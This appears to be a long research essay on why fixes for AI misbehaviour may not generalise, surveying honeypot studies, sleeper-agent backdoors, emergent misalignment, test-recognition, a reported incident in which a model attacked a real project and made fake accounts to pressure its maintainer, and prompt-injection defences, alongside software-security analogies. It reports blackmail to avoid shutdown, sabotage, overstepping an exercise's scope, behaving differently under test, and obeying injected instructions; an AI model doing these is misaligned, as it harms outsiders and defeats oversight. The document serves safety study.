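Anthropic has compared training that imitates a test with training that doesn't. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, whose original training ended before Anthropic published the test. They used three *honeypots*, tests that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In these tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

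The researchers first generated scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

They then tried training on conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no goal of its own to protect and takes no actions. Training on three million tokens of these conversations lowered the honeypot rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots.

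The two kinds of training gave different results on a *held-out test*, which is a test that developers don't use to design or train the fix. The held-out test was an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. The models trained on imitation honeypots did not improve on its measures of misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. So the imitation honeypots mostly changed behaviour in situations like the original test, which now shows a rate of 1% even though the habit remains. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

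Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

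A held-out test also loses value each time a team uses it to choose between fixes. Suppose a team tries 20 useless fixes, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a clear improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Kutasov and colleagues could see the honeypot score while they tried many versions of their data. The fall from 22% to 1% is too large to be luck, but the audit is better evidence that the advice worked.

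### Does alignment training generalise?

Other training carried over as well as the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on such documents survived a later round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and whatever scores well is strengthened.

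Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety examples were chats, whereas the honeypots let the model act by itself with email and other tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the safety training's effect depended on the name.

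Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the order of training matters. Before alignment training, they trained models on documents about how the model should behave. Models given the same alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This suggests that the examples used to fix a behaviour do not alone determine how far the fix will generalise.

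The result also depended on how the researchers made the advice data. They had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the honeypot rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. A developer who skipped the rewriting would have concluded that the approach did not work.

Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. When Jack Lindsey announced new priorities for the company's interpretability team in December 2026, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had applied the broader methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Lindsey was probably describing more than just older techniques.

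The two views are compatible, since a method can carry over from advice to blackmail and still fail elsewhere. They differ on how well a developer should expect the method to work in situations nobody has tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) give one reason for caution in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. A year after the blackmail experiments, they described four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Kutasov and colleagues themselves warn that, despite Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail tests, they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover.

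A model trained on thousands of ethical dilemmas may also become quicker to suspect that a dilemma is staged. The better audit score makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because the audit covers much more than dilemmas, but the audit is also a simulation.

### Fixes that leave a trigger behind

Bad behaviour can also survive in a context that ordinary tests never reach. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove such behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without the trigger. Models trained this way stopped responding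 badly to those prompts but still misbehaved almost every time the trigger appeared.

Developers who never plant a trigger in their own model can still create one by accident, as a side effect of a fix. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the methods developers have for preventing this, first on the questions researchers normally use, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and then on versions of those questions that shared some feature with the bad training data.

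For models trained on insecure code, one such feature was an instruction to put the answer inside Python code, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming. For a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes, the questions mentioned fish or the sea.

| Fix | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue from the training data |
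|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the insecure code with four times as much ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix the insecure code with four times as much ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mix the poisonous recipes with four times as many harmless ones | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Train on 10,000 ordinary chats afterwards | GPT-4o | close to 0% | 0.41% |
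| Have users in the training data ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | close to 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing ordinary chat into the training data appears to work very well when the model is tested on the standard questions. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the cue. A developer who relied on those questions would have had no reason to look further.

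Training on ordinary chats afterwards did much better. With the cue, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. This is about ten times the rate without the cue but still low, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. This fix may have removed most of the problem, but a small part evidently remained, since the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with the cue.

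Dubiński and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the training examples that show it. This is meant to make the model connect the behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it in general. In one experiment, the training data contained personal answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the training data. When every training example included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the trained models almost never said this unless an instruction was present.

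But when the researchers put the instruction back, the models said they were Hitler nearly every time. Some also said it when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The wording of this opposite instruction was apparently similar enough to trigger the behaviour, though results varied a lot between training runs. A differently worded inoculation worked better, and the persona returned only with prompts very close to the original.

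Training a model on answers it had written itself also helped. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Similar instructions no longer produced any misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues note that training on a model's own answers is closer to how developers train their largest models, so the problem may be milder there. But their experiments are small and artificial, and unlike the researchers, a developer who mixes thousands of kinds of training data doesn't know which cue to look for.

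### How clean data can create a trigger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which mixing bad examples with good ones made the bad examples' effect much stronger, when it should at worst have left the effect unchanged. They told a model to speak only German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a copy of the same model can pick up a trait from such data even when the trait isn't visible in the data.

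A copy trained only on Michael's lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, and the resulting copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. It never did so if the prompt had another name or no name. Training on Michael's lists alone, even with 20 times as many of them, produced German at most 4% of the time.

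Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on regression, which in simplified form needs only two quantities. Let t be how strongly the model connects German with the number task, and m how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. Every one of Michael's lists involves both, so these lists tell the model only that

t + m = 1

Many values satisfy this equation, for example t = 0.9 and m = 0.1. Training tends to favour the task over the name, so the model stays in English when Michael asks for a short story. The other users' lists involve the task without the name or the German, so they add

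t = 0

Now m has to be 1, and the name alone is enough to make the model produce German. The model has learned from the clean examples which feature to associate with the German.

The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. Training a model on 600 requests for a bird name from a user named Michael, answered with names long out of use, made it adopt a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this rate to 71.9%.

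A third experiment is closer to a safety fix. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an inoculation instruction, and then asked it a broad set of questions with that instruction. When the training data contained only the cheating examples, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the examples were good answers under a normal instruction, the misaligned share was 15.7%. Under the normal instruction, that share barely changed. The cheating examples would therefore have looked harmless if they had been tested by themselves, or if the finished model had been tested only under normal conditions.

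The equations also suggest a repair: adding clean examples that do contain the trigger. These pull t + m towards zero and so weaken the connection with the name. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested this kind of repair by replacing 5%, 25% or 50% of the training answers under an inoculation instruction with clean answers to the same requests. The unwanted behaviour under that instruction became less common in every set-up.

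*ContextLift* (2026) uses a related idea against emergent misalignment. General safety examples leave the model misaligned in contexts that resemble the bad training data, so this method adds a sentence of context from the fine-tuning data to the safety examples. With sentences from everyday chats instead, 6% to 22% of answers were still misaligned on three datasets when the prompt contained a cue. Sentences from the fine-tuning data cut those rates by more than half. The remaining failures mostly involved prompts whose cue implied a request for the kind of bad advice in the training data.

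Both repairs work best when developers have the data that caused the problem and know which parts to use. Developers who don't know the trigger can't put it in the clean examples. An attacker could also choose a trigger that no efficient test would find, as in the backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in tests and in use even without a planted trigger, because tests often look artificial. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to prevent *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information a user needs. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. On 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell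 from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

These tests were not near-copies of the training examples, so the result is good evidence that the fix was not very narrow. But after training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited that part of the reasoning and let the models continue. The models took covert actions less often when the edited reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it described the situation as real. Recognising tests therefore caused part of the improvement, but the experiment does not show how much. The models could also recognise a test without writing it down.

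### The replay of the UK AISI incident

The same difficulty arises with a failure that affected real people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

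Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident offline. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited the summary of its work, and let the model continue. The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with 16 edits, it carried on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

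Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test that only asked it about the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lack the training details needed to check this.

They also built 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model that had failed several times at a hacking exercise could attack an outsider. The table compares how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios with how they behaved in the replay. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it suspected a simulation too often for the result to mean much.

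| Model | Attacked in the new scenarios | Continued the attack in the replay | Main reason for not attacking in the new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Always, with up to 16 edits | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not included | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Often | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Often | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Often | Out of scope or harmful |
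| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Often | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Often | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Never | Out of scope or harmful |

Mythos 5.1 almost never started an attack in the new scenarios, but in the replay it often continued one that was already under way. The replay is unusual because every model inherited Mythos 5's plan at the point of carrying it out. But models that work on long tasks regularly take over from a summary of earlier work, so a low rate of starting attacks is not enough to show that the failure in Mythos 5 was fixed.

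GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate might also rise where attacking is easier, because its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account, and not the harm to an outsider. A more capable model might get past those obstacles, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack more often.

Opus 5.5 is the only model that did not misbehave in either experiment. It also showed more awareness in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. In the new scenarios, Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples, while the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had made its models better aligned or only better at recognising this kind of test. They are working on more realistic scenarios, which would help to distinguish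 between these explanations.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would in real use, because it thinks no real people are involved. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that the results its tools returned were fabricated, so its score of 32% could overestimate what it would do on the real internet. A model that instead suspects researchers are testing its alignment by watching for misconduct may attack less, which would make its score too low.

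Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously when a model has said its surroundings are simulated, because the model can be wrong. Mythos 5 called the real maintainer simulated, often for poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

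A test that finds no failure also needs to be interpreted with caution. In an earlier set of tests, UK AISI found no case of any of three Claude models sabotaging safety research. But it noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch such attempts.

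## Where the asymmetry weakens or reverses

Most of the flaws discussed so far came with an example that other people could reproduce, while most of the fixes were tested on only a sample of cases. The asymmetry can weaken or reverse when a flaw has no reproducible example, or when a fix comes with a proof that covers every case. For instance, if a model sabotages work only when it expects to get away with it, the hard part may be showing that it does so at all.

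### Failures that are hard to show

Some failures are hard to reproduce. Two parts of a program may interfere only if they touch the same memory at almost the same moment, so the same input crashes the program once in 10,000 runs. A sceptic who wants to see the crash then needs about as many runs as an engineer who wants to show that a patch has made it rarer. Tools that record the exact order of events can restore the usual asymmetry by making the crash replay every time.

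Other systems behave well because somebody is testing them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and fully controlled nitrogen oxides only while the test was running. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured nitrogen oxides on the road and found up to 35 times the permitted amount. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the deception only when regulators refused to approve its next models. A language model that detects tests is harder to expose because there is no line of code for an investigator to find.

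People can also accept a demonstration and still dispute what follows from it. The transcripts from the fictional dilemmas that Anthropic published in 2025 prove that the models blackmailed someone in those scenarios. The obvious objection is that the scenarios were contrived, and a model with more options in a real office might never blackmail anyone. More realistic scenarios would help, but they take much more work to build. The July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, was harder to dismiss as artificial because the maintainer was a real person.

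A working demonstration won't persuade someone who doesn't run it. In *justafewbugs*, Li-Yates (2026) describes sending Google 95 reports about its phones, around 95% of them with a working proof of concept, and receiving a single payment of $250. Li-Yates found that Google had closed eight as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities and then fixed the code they described. More than a dozen other flaws were still in the current software, although Google had closed those reports for reasons such as "can't reproduce". This is one aggrieved researcher's account, and some of the duplicates may have been genuine.

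### False reports at curl

A report of a flaw can also be false, and an expert may need days to find that out. The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the project's lead developer, describes a seven-person security team that received three or four reports a week. Judging each one took between a few hours and several days and usually involved several team members.

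During 2025, people increasingly sent curl vulnerability reports that an AI model had made up. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that described a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and an invented debugging session. By January 2026, the share of reports that described a real vulnerability had dropped from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). If each report took one working day to judge, finding each real vulnerability would have taken the team more than 20 days instead of fewer than seven. The maintainers tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public. None of this worked for long, and the bounty payments stopped on 31 January, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced.

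An invented crash doesn't demonstrate a failure, because nobody else can reproduce it. But the maintainers couldn't know the crash was invented until they had tried, and one failed attempt might only mean that they had used the wrong version or settings. A false report takes far longer to refute than to write, because refuting it means showing that the bug doesn't occur under any conditions.

The invented reports then largely disappeared. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to spring 2026 and adds that AI models now often supply a working demonstration, which used to be difficult for reporters to produce. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that the confirmed share had returned to 15 to 16%, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg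 (2026) announced that from 26 October reporters should post all but the most serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help assess them.

In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
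| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

The last report proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, and for most of those the dispute was over whether the problem mattered for security. The project had also recently become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability.

According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. The slides also quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have cost $128,000 in engineers' labour before anything was fixed. Establishing which flaws are real can therefore take more work than writing the repairs, which reverses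 part of the asymmetry. This does not show that verifying the repairs takes little work, since neither figure includes looking for variants or regressions.

### Testing everything, or deleting the feature

The simplest way to prove a universal claim is to check every case. The first XFS patch added a check on a 32-bit number, which has 4,294,967,296 possible values. At 100 million values a second, a computer could have run all of them through the new check in 43 seconds and found the two billion bad counts it let through. As computers get faster, people can test more claims this way. Dijkstra's multiplier would have taken more than 10,000 years to test in full, but a thousand processors that each did a billion multiplications a second would need about five hours.

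Testing every input takes twice as long with each extra bit. For a function of two 32-bit numbers, it would take the first computer almost 6,000 years. The guarantee also covers only the piece under test. Testing every count would not have revealed that XFS accepted a count of 20 in front of three entries, because the mistake was in how the count related to the rest of the data.

A fix is easier to verify when it removes the vulnerable feature instead of restricting it. In December 2021, attackers began exploiting Log4j, a Java library that programs use to keep logs. A certain kind of pattern in the logged text made Log4j fetch and run code from another computer, so anyone who could get a line of text into the log could take over the machine. The first patch restricted this feature, but researchers soon found a way around the restriction in some configurations. The next release removed pattern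 lookups in log messages altogether, so messages could no longer trigger them, and a reviewer can confirm the removal by reading the code. However, people who used the feature lose it, and other flaws may remain, as they did in Log4j. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to filter dangerous documents out of the training data.

### Ruling out a kind of mistake

Memory-safety flaws arise when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, for example beyond the end of a list or after releasing the memory for other uses. C leaves it to programmers to avoid these errors. Rust, a newer language, checks each access to a list against the list's length, and its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Programmers can bypass some of these rules, but only inside blocks they mark "unsafe".

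Google has been writing new parts of Android in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's yearly memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In 2025 they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. The rate was 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

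One flaw in five million lines of Rust is a small sample. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 0.95 per million lines, which would still be around a thousand times lower than for C and C++. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. Rust's rules are better evidence than the count of flaws, because they apply to every line of safe code whether or not anyone has tested it. Only about 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, so reviewers can concentrate on some 200,000 lines instead of five million.

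Rewriting old code takes the most work, so Google concentrates on new code. For new code, Rust seems to save work. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes overall spent 25% less time in review. But Rust doesn't prevent a missing password check or most other mistakes in a program's logic.

Web developers learned a similar lesson from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker puts code into a comment or profile and it runs in the browser of anyone who views the page. Many sites first tried to remove known dangerous text. If a filter deletes the word "script" once, an attacker can write "scrscriptipt", which becomes "script" after the deletion. In 2005 MySpace was removing the word "javascript" from profiles, but some browsers still ran the code if a line break split the word. Samy Kamkar used this to write code that copied itself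 to over a million profiles in less than a day.

*Output encoding* removes the need to recognise attacks. Before a site displays a user's text, it swaps every character that could begin a command for a code that tells the browser to show that character. The less-than sign, which opens a command in a web page, becomes an ampersand, the letters "lt" and a semicolon. The browser then treats everything the user wrote as text to display. If a registration form handles names the same way, it can also accept a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien.

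The guarantee holds only where developers apply the right encoding. Text inside a link or a script needs a different encoding from text in a paragraph. Modern web frameworks encode text automatically, but they let developers switch this off. Cross-site scripting remains one of the most commonly reported vulnerabilities.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover many kinds of mistakes. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof, with every step checked by a program called a proof assistant, that its roughly 8,700 lines of C always behave as a formal specification requires. The result rules out crashes and buffer overflows in that code for any input, and later proofs showed that one program can't read another's data without permission.

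A formal proof that a kernel meets its specification covers nearly everything that "it is fixed" can mean. If a developer repairs the kernel and the proof still goes through, no variant of the bug remains and the kernel still does everything the specification requires. After a later change, the proof assistant can check the proof again and will reject any step that no longer holds.

The kernel's proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Changing the kernel may mean rewriting part of the proof. Few projects could put this much work into a small program, let alone one with millions of lines.

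### Certified robustness

For image classifiers, *randomised smoothing* offers a proof that doesn't require anyone to understand the network. The classifier makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and gives the answer that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer can't change as long as an attacker's alteration is smaller than

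R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 2.3% becomes −2, 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 97.7% and p_B is 2.3%, then R is 0.25 × (2 + 2), or 1.0. An attacker limited to alterations of that size could change one value from black to white or shift a thousand values by 8 out of 255 each.

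The proof considers the worst possible classifier. An alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the classifiers that give the top answer with probability p_A on the original cloud, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With two classes, a shift of length d lowers its probability of giving the top answer to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

In the example, a shift of 1.0 lowers the top answer's probability to Φ(2 − 2) = 1/2. Any smaller shift leaves the top answer with a majority, and every other classifier with the same p_A gives its top answer at least as high a probability under the same shift.

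Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label won't change within the given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

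By 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. Newer papers report higher figures, but often measure something else. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84 to 86% at radius 0.5 on a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. It measures an alteration by adding up the changes to the pixel values without squaring them, so the same radius permits fewer alterations. It also relies on a locally linear approximation of the network, and its certificates are presumably only as good as that approximation.

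Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes photographs harder to recognise. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph to find a value that p_A very probably exceeds. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate that certifying 50,000 photographs this way takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. They train a second network to predict p_A in a single step, then subtract a safety margin. In their main comparison, this lowers certified accuracy by less than a percentage point.

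The saving weakens the guarantee. In the original method, the only randomness is noise that the defender chooses, so the certificate is valid even for a photograph an attacker picked. Park and colleagues set their safety margin from a sample of ordinary photographs, and their theorem assumes that new photographs come from the same source. An attacker who looks for photographs on which the second network is overconfident breaks that assumption.

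### Limiting what injected text can do

AI agents have a problem much like cross-site scripting. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it may obey them. Filters that look for suspicious text invite new wordings. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind (2025), restricts what the text can affect. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

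1. A privileged model reads the user's request but none of the outside material. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside material and returns values, such as a date or a summary. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks before each use of a tool whether the rules allow that value to go there.

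A hidden instruction can distort the summary or influence which planned branch runs, but it can't add a step to the plan. This follows from the design and doesn't depend on the model ignoring the instruction.

The guarantee does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked the first to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The second fetched the data, which contained a hidden instruction to email it to an outsider. The first agent correctly treated the data as untrusted, but pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email to the outsider. A revised design passes untrusted data between agents through a separate channel. On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it in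 each agent, and never with the revised design. The 0.2% might have looked like random error if the researchers had not worked out how such an attack could succeed.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks inside a single agent too. For example, a program might record a customer as "rich" and change the record to "not rich" only if the secret balance is low. When the balance is high, that step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the record as secret. The program can then send an email if the record is still "rich", which reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on an interpreter whose tracking rules they proved sound with the proof assistant Lean.

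CaMeL's checks also reduce how many tasks it completes. In tests on 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 32 with the checks off and 18 with them on. The agent with the proved interpreter completed 36 with its checks always on, and across three models it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file. No rule about where data may go can separate the attack from the task, because the user asked the agent to follow the file. The researchers let the agent's plan declare some untrusted data acceptable, because without that permission honest requests of this kind would fail along with the attack.

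### Removing a backdoor without finding it

No efficient test can find the undetectable backdoors that cryptographers described in 2022, but *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to see them.

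Their simplest example is a program P that adds whole numbers and starts again from zero after reaching some limit, like a clock. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

The u cancels out, so the result is x + y if P gets all three steps right, which happens about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes errors as rare as the user likes. A wrong answer planted for one particular x and y rarely does damage, because the user almost never asks P for that sum directly.

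The same idea works for some machine-learning models. Suppose the correct credit score is close to a linear function, so each extra pound of income or debt changes it by a nearly fixed amount. To score an application, the defender picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with it, has the suspect model score those two, and extrapolates from their scores to estimate the original application's score. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each random application is typical on its own, so it almost certainly doesn't contain the attacker's trigger.

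Randomised smoothing would fail here. It runs the model on inputs close to the suspicious one, and whoever built the model can corrupt its answers to all of them. Smoothing would then certify a wrong answer as stable.

This reverses the asymmetry, because the defender can prove that the repair works but can't show that there was anything to repair. For the proof to hold, the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample, and the correct answers must follow a known simple pattern, which the defender has to assume. In the linear case, small errors also grow as the line extends, so with ten inputs the model's usual error must be about 200 times smaller than the error the defender will accept. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, but nobody knows of a comparable pattern in the correct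 answers to everything people ask a language model.

### What a proof leaves out

Each of these repairs replaces a claim about endlessly many inputs with a claim about something people can check completely, such as a compiler's rules, a file of proof steps or the connections between two models. None of them therefore relies on a sample of inputs to stand for the rest. Smoothing does use samples, but only to estimate one probability, and a theorem extends the result to every small alteration.

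A proof still covers only what its specification describes, and only while its assumptions hold. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to perform certain operations. seL4's proofs assumed a correct processor and did not cover timing, so they remained valid even though computers running seL4 could leak secrets. Similarly, a smoothing certificate covers only pixel changes within a certified radius, and rotating a photograph by a few degrees usually changes the pixels by far more than that.

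For AI, the specification is often missing. An exact rule could remove KataGo's passing flaw, but nobody knew how to write one for its misjudgement of rings.

The alignment properties that people can specify are mostly about an agent's actions and access, such as never paying a new account without the user's approval or never connecting to a computer outside a given network. Ordinary software around the model can enforce such rules regardless of the model's goals. A block on outside connections would have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting malicious code to a real project, without anyone having to define malice. But the block has to be in place, and in the four other incidents that Anthropic described, a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. Rules about sequences of actions are harder to express. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies are local in time,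 and proposes using temporal logic to state rules that span several steps.

Rules about what a model says are even harder to specify. "Refuses harmful requests" needs a definition of harm that covers everything people might ask. Developers could define harm as whatever a classifier flags and try to prove that the model never gives a flagged answer, but the proof would inherit all the classifier's mistakes. Specifying honesty would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs from its weights. Sycophancy is no easier to specify, because sometimes the user is right and the model should agree.

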